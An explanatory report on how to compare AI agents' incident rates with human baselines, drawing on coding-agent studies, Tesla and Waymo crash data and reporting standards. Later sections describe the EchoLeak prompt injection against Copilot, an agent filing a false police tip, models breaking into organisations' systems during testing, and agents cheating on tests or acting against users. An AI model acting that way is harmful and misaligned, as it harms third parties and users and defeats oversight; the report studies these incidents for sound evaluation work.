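The restriction to outsiders matters because a project's own maintainers can accept their agents' work without asking anybody. Russo found that project owners or members started 43.8% of agents' pull requests but wrote 27.8% of people's. In Russo's data, which cover both insiders and outsiders, 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes without review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

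The five repositories covered by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) were less permissive, accepting 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Among pull requests that nobody else had approved, they accepted 12% of agents' and 61% of people's. Soualhi and Suleiman studied only accepted pull requests, so their figures leave out the agent work that maintainers rejected.

Unequal review shifts several measures in different directions. Suppose an agent opens 1,000 pull requests and people open another 1,000, and 100 in each group contain a fault. Reviewers read 60% of the agent's pull requests and 80% of the people's, chosen without regard to faults. They reject half of the faulty ones they read, and the project accepts everything else.

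*Invented data: equally faulty work with unequal review*

| Measure | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that reviewers find | 30 | 40 |
| Pull requests accepted | 970 (97%) | 960 (96%) |
| Faults among accepted pull requests | 70 (7.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

Reviewers made fewer complaints about the agent's code and accepted it slightly more often, but it later caused more incidents. The agent and the people wrote equally faulty code, so all three differences came from the reviewers.

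Less review probably explains some, but not all, of the extra fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. If their projects had the review rates that Soualhi and Suleiman report, and reviewers caught half of all faults in the code they read, less review would make accepted agent code about 16% more faulty than human code. Reviewers would have to catch almost 90% of faults for less review to explain the whole difference, and that rate seems too high.

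Xia and Miller's data fit this explanation. In the projects they studied, each additional 10 percentage points of changes accepted without review was associated with about 6% more later maintenance of agents' code, relative to people's. But projects that skip reviews may also have weaker tests or give their agents riskier tasks, so the lack of review may not be the cause.

### AI in the human group, and people in the agent group

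Public projects have the same problem with missing signatures as companies do, and it has grown as AI use has spread. Russo counted pull requests as human if they didn't come from known agents or bots, but acknowledges that the people who submitted them may have used an assistant that left no trace. Xia and Miller recognised agents by names and signatures in commits, which misses agents that left neither.

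If a share $u$ of the "human" work really comes from agents, and agents have $R$ times the fault rate of people, the study observes the ratio

$$
R_{\text{observed}} = \frac{R}{(1-u) + uR}
$$

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.59 within repositories. If 20% of the pull requests they counted as human were really agents' work, and that work was as faulty as the labelled agent work, the true ratio would be about 1.87. But developers who submit an agent's code under their own name may check it more carefully. If that made it less faulty than code they wrote without AI, it would lower the human baseline's fault rate and raise the measured ratio.

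The agent group also includes some code written by people. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the important changes in 67.1% of them, and the agent and a person had both made important changes in 21.8%. A person had made all the important changes in 6.2%, and the rest were unclear. Leaving out the pull requests that people had written barely changed the hazard ratio.

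Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent pull requests also come from the account of a developer who often works on the project. Such studies therefore compare agent-written work with other work, rather than agents with people working alone. One remedy is to compare the same developers' work with and without an agent. Farrag cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues that did this and found that projects accepted pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the same developers' other pull requests. This comparison controls for the developer's skill and reputation, but not for the developer's choice of which tasks to give Claude Code.

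### The most likely answer

In popular open-source projects in 2025, agents' accepted code probably needed more bug fixes than people's. The best evidence is the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, because it compares work from the same repositories and period, uses an outcome close to an incident, and had people check its judgements. Xia and Miller found an excess of similar size using a different method and newer data that runs to May 2026. CodeRabbit's result agrees but adds little, because its sample is small, it defines an issue broadly, and the company has a commercial interest.

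The study by Rahman and colleagues is a reason for caution about the size of the difference. It is also good evidence against the idea that agents' code is disposable. They found no sign that developers rewrite agents' code sooner than people's, and in the first two weeks developers changed both at almost the same rate.

These results don't show that people would have made fewer faults on the agents' tasks. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty. Their odds ratio of 1.62 has an E-value of 2.6, but the E-value of its lower confidence limit is only 1.4. A fairly weak hidden difference, together with chance, could therefore explain the result, but only if agents got the more fault-prone tasks. Adjusting for the type of task, as Rahman and colleagues also did, helps only a little, because a "bug fix" can be a corrected typo or a week's work on a database.

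The studies also cover a narrow part of agents' work. Rahman and colleagues kept only 1,470 of the 932,791 agent pull requests in AIDev. Each had to be accepted, add at least one line of source code, and belong to an established project with human work in the same repository. Most AIDev repositories have no human pull requests in the data set for comparison. A company whose engineers review everything, or whose agents work on old private code, could get a different result.

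Most of the agents in these studies are also out of date. AIDev's human pull requests date from January to June 2025, and Codex and Copilot's coding agent appear in the data only from that May. The records identify the product that opened each pull request, such as Codex or Devin, but the same product has since run on several newer models. The fix rates describe agents that companies no longer use, so the ratio of 1.62 may not apply to current ones.

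## Automated driving, where the comparison is most developed

Researchers have compared automated driving with human driving for about a decade, with better data than anyone has for coding agents. Police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive, so the human baseline doesn't depend on one company's records.

Selection skews the crash rates of Tesla and Waymo in opposite directions. Tesla's drivers choose when to switch on its driver assistance, and they have used it most on the roads where crashes are rarest. Waymo's robotaxis go where customers send them, which has meant more driving than usual in busy districts and late at night. Crude crash rates therefore make Tesla's system look safer than it is and Waymo's look more dangerous than it is.

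### Autopilot on the freeway

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examines Tesla's published quarterly crash rates for July 2018 to March 2021. On average, Teslas had 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than when people drove them with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

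A study that recorded 25 Teslas, many of them around Boston, found that 93% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. Tesla gave no crash rates by road type, so Goodall used the ratio from a study of 3,500 American drivers, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

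The adjustment for early 2021 shows how this works. Autopilot's crude rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its freeway rate was $r$, then

$$
0.93\,r + 0.07 \times 2.01\,r = 23.9
$$

so $r$ was 22.3, and the rate on other roads was 44.9. The 3,500 drivers did 28% of their miles on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would have been 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6. The same calculation hardly changes the manual rate, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving already had a similar mix. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%.

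Over all 11 quarters, the adjustment cut Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher than the manual rate. Even 10% may overstate the advantage, because drivers often switched Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the freeway, when crashes are more likely. The adjustment also assumes that the ratio of 2.01 holds for Autopilot, which no one could check from Tesla's reports.

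Goodall adjusted separately for drivers' ages. Tesla owners were mostly middle-aged or older, with few of the young drivers who crash most. Adjusting to match the ages of American drivers overall raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. This correction matters when comparing Tesla drivers with the public, but it barely affects a comparison of Autopilot with manual driving if the same owners do both. Goodall could not compare Tesla's rates directly with the public's because Tesla's reports did not define a crash clearly enough.

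### Tesla's present method

Tesla now reports on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets but still requires an attentive driver. Tesla has also improved its method. Its *Article 39*, a document supporting its request for approval in Europe, separates four classes of road and compares FSD with people driving other Teslas. Tesla classes a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys. It counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, to include cases in which the driver takes over at the last moment.

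The document gives enough detail to standardise the result. The table does this by applying the crash rates of manually driven Teslas with active safety features to the miles FSD drove in North America between January and October 2025.

| Road | FSD miles (millions) | Manual rate per million miles | Expected major collisions | Observed with FSD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 0.213 | 257 | 142 | 0.55 |
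| Arterial | 201 | 0.459 | 92 | 29 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 0.760 | 321 | 162 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 82 | 0.999 | 82 | 49 | 0.60 |
| All (rounded) | 1,912 | – | 753 | 382 | 0.51 |

The crude rates are 0.200 per million miles with FSD and 0.507 without it, a reduction of 61%. After standardisation, the reduction is 49%. Road type matters less than it did for Autopilot because FSD does more of its driving in towns than Autopilot did. Highways account for 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles.

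More recent figures combine all roads. In July, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* that Tesla's American vehicles went 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million when people drove them with active safety features. The crude collision rate was therefore 60% lower with FSD, close to the reduction for 2025.

Such crude figures will change as drivers use FSD in different places. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software drove as well as before.

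Tesla argues that comparing vehicles within its own fleet is the most direct method, because the same equipment records every crash. This is an advantage because both sides of the comparison use the same definition of a crash, and nobody has to remember to report one.

Tesla also compares FSD with the average American vehicle, which produces much larger safety claims with weaker support. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had based an earlier claim of "10 times safer" on a comparison of its own airbag-deployment crashes with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. When a University of Michigan researcher counted airbag crashes on both sides, the factor of ten fell to about three. Tesla says the tow-away data are the closest federal match to its own threshold, but according to Reuters the same data identify airbag crashes.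 Teslas are also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years compared with 12.8 for all American vehicles, and newer cars of most makes have safety features that older ones lack.

### Koopman's objections

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety, reviews Tesla's November 2025 figures and objects first to the choice of baseline. Tesla reported 8.9 million highway miles per major collision with FSD and 1.5 million for the average American vehicle, a factor of 5.9. The factor is only 1.8 when the baseline is manually driven Teslas with active safety features, which went 5 million miles per major collision.

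Several of the other objections also apply to the comparison within Tesla's fleet. Drivers probably use FSD on easier miles, even on the same class of road. For example, FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which leaves a person to drive in conditions that are dangerous for anyone. People who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers or live near better roads. In the European document, the FSD figures also cover only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group has no such restriction.

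Tesla acknowledges that it does not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres. These differences could fully explain the adjusted ratio of 0.51 only if they made FSD's miles about half as risky as manual miles on the same kind of road. Road class distorted the crude ratio by a factor of 1.29. Another difference of that size would raise the adjusted ratio only from 0.51 to about 0.65, though several together could raise it further.

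Koopman also criticises the five-second rule, since drivers can take longer than that to react to an unexpected danger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver assistance system switches off. The longer limit can catch more of the crashes that FSD led to, but it can also include some that happened well after the driver took over. The five-second rule could explain the entire difference in the table only if about 350 crashes fell between the two limits, nearly as many as the 382 that Tesla counted. That seems unlikely, but Tesla could settle the question by publishing its results under both limits.

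Another objection is that Tesla's data can miss severe crashes. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes that destroyed the equipment that should have reported them to Tesla. Missing such crashes makes Teslas look safer relative to other vehicles, whose crashes reach federal databases through the police. It has less effect on the comparison between FSD and manual driving in Teslas, since such crashes go unreported in both cases, unless FSD's worst crashes are more destructive than those in manual driving.

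Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be safer or more dangerous, and that we can't tell which from Tesla's report. This seems slightly too harsh for the within-fleet figures. If FSD had no effect, it would take a lot of hidden sorting to produce them, and the difference is in the same direction on all four classes of road. But the figures don't justify saying that FSD halves a driver's risk. They also describe a person supervising FSD, so they can't show how it would perform alone.

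### Giving people Waymo's routes and hours

A Waymo robotaxi has no human driver to take over on difficult stretches. But the company chooses the service area and customers choose the trips within it, so the human baseline has to match the places and hours in which the robotaxis drive.

Waymo researchers set out a way to make this comparison in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). It is a form of indirect standardisation in which the strata are areas of a city.

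1. Divide the city into small squares, of about 1.27 square kilometres each.
2. In every square, divide the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove there.
3. Multiply each square's human crash rate by Waymo's miles in that square.
4. Add up the results and divide by Waymo's total miles.

If $m_s$ is Waymo's mileage in square $s$ and $\lambda_s$ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

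$$
\frac{\sum_s m_s \lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}
$$

Adjusting the human crash rate to match where Waymo drives within San Francisco raised it from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles. A fleet with 7 such crashes per million miles would look 19% worse than human drivers before the adjustment and 13% better after it.

The same method works for hours of the day. The next table uses the paper's San Francisco data on crashes with airbag deployments, where a relative rate of 1 is the city's average.

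| Time | Share of human miles | Share of Waymo's miles | Relative human crash rate | Waymo's share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.87 | 0.105 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 14.9% | 9.0% | 0.52 | 0.047 |
| 9 am to 3.30 pm | 37.9% | 15.7% | 0.87 | 0.137 |
| 3.30 pm to 6.30 pm | 20.4% | 29.2% | 0.85 | 0.248 |
| 6.30 pm to 3 am | 24.1% | 40.5% | 1.52 | 0.616 |

The last column adds up to 1.15, so if people drove at the same hours as Waymo, they would have about 15% more of these crashes per mile than they do now. Chen and colleagues report 16%, presumably from unrounded figures. More than half of the increase comes from driving between 6.30 pm and 3 am, when Waymo did 40.5% of its driving and people did 24.1% of theirs. The rest comes from Waymo driving more before dawn and less in the safer hours from 6 am to 3.30 pm.

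The correction can change direction as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset district, where people crash less than elsewhere in the city, so the adjusted benchmark was lower than the city average. The benchmark rose above that average as the cars moved into the busier northeast, so an evaluator who kept the original weights would soon have had the wrong benchmark.

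Chen and colleagues had to adjust for place and time separately. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for both together, using detailed traffic data from four areas where Waymo operates, and compared the result with data from 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. Between midnight and 4 am at weekends, human crash rates were 2.67 to 6.23 times the overall average, depending on the outcome and place. People driving in the same mix of places, days and hours as Waymo would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate.

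| Outcome | Waymo compared with the adjusted benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The adjustment makes Waymo look better, but without the factor of 1.41 to 1.71, Waymo's injury crash rate would still have been about 69% to 75% lower than people's. A gap this large can remain even if the benchmark is off by a fair amount, whereas Autopilot's 43% gap mostly disappeared after a single correction.

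Waymo's own figures through June 2026, which adjust for location but not time of day, also show 82% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 96% for crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, in which the car behind may be at fault.

### Which crashes would a person have reported?

All of those studies come from Waymo. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an outside comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024.

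These reports include far more minor crashes than police records do. Until 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. People often don't tell the police about much more serious crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. The researchers therefore removed duplicates, kept only real crashes that happened on public roads under automated control, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a deployed airbag as sufficient reason to report, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

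Of 736 crashes, 22% were reportable under this test. Waymo accounted for 89 of the reportable crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. Its driverless rate was therefore 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 4.0. If 22% of Waymo's driverless crashes were reportable, as in the whole sample, its rate before this test was applied would have been about 5.8, or 45% above the human rate, so the definition of a crash would have determined whether Waymo or human drivers looked safer.

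The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven little there. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is odd because Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, more than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Incomplete police records may partly explain this. Chen and colleagues warn that some Californian agencies record few or no crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers look safer in a count of all reportable crashes. That could affect San Francisco more than Los Angeles, but nobody has shown that it does.

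Judging what a person would have reported is subjective. For injuries, Waymo's researchers instead leave Waymo's count unchanged and raise the human one, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This multiplies the human rate by 1 ÷ 0.68, or 1.47. A single national percentage may be wrong for a particular city, but even without the adjustment, the 82% reduction through June 2026 would be about 74%.

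### Limits that remain

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, also found that counting tows as a sign of severity in the federal reports makes automated vehicles look worse. Operators often tow an automated car because it can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

Empty cars have the opposite effect. About half of the driverless vehicles that crashed had no passengers, so nobody inside could be hurt. Among the more severe crashes that Jang compared, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Injuries avoided because a car was empty are a real benefit to the public,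 but they are not evidence of better driving.

Vehicle age is a problem for Waymo's comparisons as well as Tesla's, because the benchmark covers passenger vehicles of all ages and Waymo's fleet is much newer than average. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, list one insurance-based benchmark restricted to recent vehicles, but those based on police reports generally lack this correction. Waymo's cars also stay off the road in very heavy rain and fog. No one knows how many miles people drive in these conditions, so the benchmark can't be weighted for them. Chen and colleagues note that such weather is relatively rare where Waymo operates, but they could not determine how it would affect the benchmark.

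Most other companies can't be assessed. IIHS judged 50 of Cruise's crashes and 10 of Zoox's to be reportable, but neither company disclosed its mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated from these counts. Federal rules don't require companies to report mileage. In June 2026, a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) urged NHTSA to demand it, along with road types and the methods behind public safety claims.

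Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares the kinds of crashes each side has. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were hit, compared with 1 for human drivers. If how often a vehicle is hit from behind is roughly proportional to its time on the road, this suggests that driverless cars rarely cause such crashes. The ratio would be misleading if driverless cars brake so abruptly that others hit them more often, and it doesn't measure how often they crash overall.

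### What carries over to software agents

An evaluator of coding agents can copy much of this. A company can divide its work by service and by time, such as ordinary days and the hours before a release, then weight engineers' incident rate in each category by the share of the agent's work that falls there. It should recalculate the weights as users delegate new work, as Waymo's expansion in San Francisco shows. Tesla's tow-away comparison is a reason to check that the threshold for an incident is the same for agents and engineers. A company that counts each task under whoever started it doesn't need a hand-off time limit like Tesla's five seconds.

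AI agents' work has no unit comparable to the mile. A mile is the same length whoever drives it, and a driver can't improve a crash rate by splitting the trip into smaller pieces. Government agencies also estimate how many miles people drive on each kind of road. Nobody makes such estimates for code changes, and no equivalent of the police keeps a separate record of what goes wrong. Crashes are also apparent at once, while a software fault can stay hidden for months.

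Selection is also harder to deal with for coding agents. Engineers often delegate a change because they expect it to be easy for the agent, whereas Waymo's customers don't usually pick a robotaxi because the route will be easy for it. Coding agents are therefore closer to Tesla's case than to Waymo's, since Tesla drivers take over when the traffic looks difficult.

For a software company, the closest equivalent to a mile driven is probably a request graded by how long it would be expected to take a human. This measure works reasonably well within one company, where the same people can grade the agent's requests and the engineers'. But an hour's work on one company's payment system may carry quite different risks from an hour's work on another's website, so evaluators can't yet build a public benchmark for software like the driving benchmarks for San Francisco and Phoenix.

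## Writing an honest report

Readers of a comparison between software agents and engineers usually have only the evaluator's own report, with no police records or official mileage to check it against. The report therefore has to include the facts readers would need to disagree with it.

### A reporting template

The table lists thirteen such facts, with the invented company's entries as examples.

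| Item | Entry for the invented company | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The exact model version and its tools, with the dates of use | Readers apply an old version's record to a new one |
| Permissions and supervision | The agent edits code and runs tests, and an engineer reviews every change before release | Readers credit the agent with its reviewers' work |
| Incident definition | A fault in the live service within 30 days of release, under a rule dated before the count began | The company redefines incidents after seeing the results |
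| Detection method | The same alerts, complaints and later repairs for both sides, judges who don't know the author, and the date of the last search | The side that people watch more closely looks worse |
| Exposure | 20,000 requests that began with the agent and 20,000 that began with engineers | An author lowers the rate by splitting jobs into small changes |
| Case mix on both sides | Routine, moderate and complex: 80%, 17.5% and 2.5% for the agent; 20%, 50% and 30% for engineers | Easy work looks like safe work |
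| Crude and adjusted rates | Crude: 0.46% and 1.36%. On the agent's case mix: 0.46% and 0.455% | The company publishes only the flattering pair |
| Estimand | The effect of starting with the agent, on the changes it now gets | Managers use a result about present tasks to justify new ones |
| Overlap and excluded tasks | The number and kind of changes that only one side made | A claim about all work rests on the safer part of it |
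| Hand-offs | Engineers finished 100 of the agent's complex changes, which count under the agent | Failures move to the person who stepped in |
| Intervals | Ratio 1.01 (0.70 to 1.46), and the number of incidents that shared a cause | Luck looks like skill |
| Sensitivity analysis | The hidden difference that would change the conclusion, and its likely direction | Readers take "adjusted" to mean "unbiased" |
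| Conflicts of interest | Who paid for the report, who ran it, who could block it and who sells the agent | Readers miss a motive for doubtful choices |

The date of the last search matters because incidents can surface late. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case from 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The newest months of any safety record therefore tend to look better than they will once late discoveries are added. If the agent's record covers the past six months and the human baseline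 covers the six months before that, the delay favours the agent.

Readers can use the conflict-of-interest entry to decide which choices to examine first. A conflict doesn't make a result wrong. For example, much of the most careful work on robotaxi crashes comes from Waymo, which has a stake in the results.

### Rewriting the 66% claim

The manager's claim was that "our agent causes 66% fewer incidents than our engineers". The arithmetic is right, but an accurate version needs about three sentences:

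> Of the 20,000 code changes that our engineers gave to the agent and then reviewed, 92 led to a recorded incident. We would have expected 91 if our engineers had written those changes, based on their own incident rates for routine, moderate and complex changes (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.70 to 1.46). The agent did worse than engineers on complex changes. Its true record may be worse than these figures suggest, because engineers probably keep the riskier changes of each kind for themselves.

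The first sentence now refers to a set of changes that engineers chose and reviewed, instead of "our agent", because the company has no data on the agent working alone or on other tasks. "Led to a recorded incident" replaces "causes" because nobody can count unnoticed faults.

The second sentence replaces "than our engineers" with an estimate of how engineers would have done on the same work. This removes the 66% figure, which came almost entirely from the agent getting easier tasks. The interval means the data are compatible with anything from the agent preventing 30% of incidents to adding 46%.

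The third sentence reports the agent's poor results on complex changes, which a ratio near 1 would otherwise hide. It leaves out the agent's lower rate on routine changes because that difference could be luck. If the company found that a few shared faults had caused most of the 25 incidents on complex changes, it would have to weaken "did worse" to "had a higher recorded rate". The last clause gives the likely direction of the remaining bias so that readers don't assume both directions are equally likely.

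A headline has room for one sentence, such as "On the work our engineers give it, our agent has had about as many incidents as we would expect from them." This headline is fair if the other sentences follow it. A company that wants to hand over more work needs a different headline, because the estimate is that the agent would have about 50% more incidents than the engineers on the changes they now make themselves.

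### Wordings that claim too much

Reports can overclaim in either direction, and both kinds of mistake often use correct numbers.

| Wording | Whom it favours | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Safer than a human" | Agent | It names no tasks, no particular humans and no level of supervision |
| "20,000 changes without serious harm, so it is safe" | Agent | The rate could still be one in 6,700 |
| "No significant difference, so it is as safe as our engineers" | Agent | The interval includes 46% more incidents |
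| "Adjusted for difficulty" | Agent | The company adjusted for three recorded grades of difficulty, and users see more than that |
| "The agent breaks the service once in every 20 changes" | People | This is true only of complex changes, which are 2.5% of its work |
| "AI incidents have doubled" | People | The amount of work that agents do may have tripled |
| "AI caused the outage" | People | An agent wrote the change, but a person may have approved it or given the agent too much access |
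| "No engineer would have done this" | People | Nobody gave engineers the same task |

The verbs in an incident report need as much care as the numbers. On the day of an incident, a company can often establish only that an agent "was involved in" it. A later report can say that the agent "caused" the incident if the investigation supports that.

### What existing standards contribute

Researchers in medicine and road safety have written checklists for this kind of report. The most widely used is STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology), published in 2007. Its 22 items include giving both unadjusted and adjusted results, explaining which confounders were adjusted for and why, accounting for the people who dropped out at each stage, and naming the study's funders. An evaluator of agents can do all of this with tasks in place of people.

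STROBE covers observational studies in general, while the TARGET statement of 2025 covers those that imitate a specific randomised trial, as the invented company's protocol does. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* reviewed 200 such studies and found inconsistent reporting and frequent omissions, which showed the need for the statement. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* explains that the statement's 21 items require researchers to specify each part of the trial they would have liked to run and how they matched it with their data.

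The invented company can do this by adding a second column to its protocol. Next to "assignment at random", it would write "engineers chose; we adjusted for the difficulty label from the day of the request". Next to "a judge who does not know the author", it might write "we hid names and descriptions, but judges could still guess the author from the code". Readers can then see where the records fall short of the trial.

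Hansford and colleagues warn that TARGET is not a tool for judging a study's quality or risk of bias. A company could fill in every item on the checklist, truthfully report that it has no record of why engineers delegate, and still have a badly biased ratio.

The closest standard for AI agents comes from driving. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE), which compares automated vehicles with human drivers after deployment.

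| Group | Recommendations, in brief |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | Make incidents and exposure comparable on both sides; aim for accuracy but default to conservative analysis; prefer outcomes that researchers can measure directly; transform the data where direct measures are too limited; quantify uncertainty |
| Transparency | Cite every data source; describe the data on both sides; describe the deployment; document each step of the analysis; document limitations |
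| Interpretation | Build on earlier work and justify the scope; ask specific questions; keep conclusions within what the design supports; be careful about inferring severe outcomes from mild ones; give rates as incidents per unit of exposure |

The conservative default applies to biases that remain after the researchers have adjusted as well as they can. For these, Scanlon and colleagues recommend running a sensitivity analysis, using an analysis that underestimates the automated system's safety, or doing both. Suppose the invented company discovers four more incidents on routine changes and can't tell whether the agent or the engineers wrote those changes. The agent's incident rate is 0.75 times the engineers' if all four count against the agent, and 0.50 times if all four count against the engineers. Under the RAVE rule, the company could publish 0.75 or both figures, but not 0.50 alone.

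Settling doubtful points against the agent suits a developer that wants to show its system is safe. It would suit a critic badly, because a company that sells code review, for example, could make every doubtful choice in its own favor and still call its analysis conservative. A fairer rule would be to settle doubtful points against whatever the report's publisher would like to be true. Several cautious choices in a row can still produce a figure that nobody believes, so the report should also give the evaluator's best estimate.

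The last recommendation, on rates, rules out a common way of presenting results. Tesla, for example, publishes miles per collision. Figures in that form are hard to combine, whereas rates can be averaged with the right weights. The invented agent makes 500 routine changes per incident and 20 complex changes per incident. For an equal mix of the two, averaging those figures gives 260 changes per incident, but the agent's rate on that mix would be 2.6%, or one incident in every 38 changes.

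Scanlon and colleagues wrote RAVE for vehicles that drive with nobody at the wheel, and excluded systems in which control passes back and forth between person and machine. Most coding agents work this way, with control passing back and forth, so an evaluator has to add entries on supervision and hand-offs. Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles, though others came from universities and insurers' research bodies.

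### Describing a single incident

An incident rate can't show why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need to know about a single incident. Investigators look for causes in the system itself, such as its training or the developer's standing instructions, and in the context, such as a web page with malicious text. They also look for errors in the agent's processing, such as overlooking a warning or carrying out a sound plan badly.

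Some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep for investigators.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Complete inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training methods, safeguards and a log of changes between versions |
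| Tools | Each tool's name and version, and the actions it allows | What the agent did with the tool, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

The case study is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Public notices described the attack but left out details that would explain why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or recognised the text as malicious and obeyed anyway. These faults would need different repairs, and an outsider can't tell them apart without the logs.

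The same evidence improves a comparison of rates. An evaluator can learn from logs that five incidents came from one fault, which widens the interval, or that an engineer had taken over before the damage happened. But Ezell and colleagues' list is about causes and doesn't include the number of tasks the agent did without an incident, so the evaluator has to get that number elsewhere.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

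Public databases collect incidents from many companies, but they can't give a rate because they have no denominator, and their numerator depends on who discloses incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles. News coverage depends on somebody noticing an incident and making it public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into three organisations' systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had detected the intrusion. If Anthropic had not searched its own transcripts and published the result, a database built from news would probably contain none of the three incidents.

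METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how misleading a count can be when read as a rate. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. This sevenfold difference more likely reflects how many individual cases each company's documents described in enough detail for METR to include than how often its agents misbehave.

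The share of incidents of a given kind in a database can also mislead, because some incidents are more likely to be included than others. None of METR's 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases. Another 18 entries are the cases METR found most interesting in its own tests, which produced more than 100 cheating solutions.

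Database summaries can also differ from their sources. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which an AI system wrote, mentions a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause of several weeks for the riskier training environments of unreleased models.

Databases are still useful when no rate is needed. One documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen. Before the invented company settles on its definition of an incident, it could check that the definition covers each case in METR's catalogue. It could also turn some of those cases into tests for its agent. A database can also alert evaluators to a new kind of failure before any one company has seen it twice.

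### Anthropic's 2026 reports against the template

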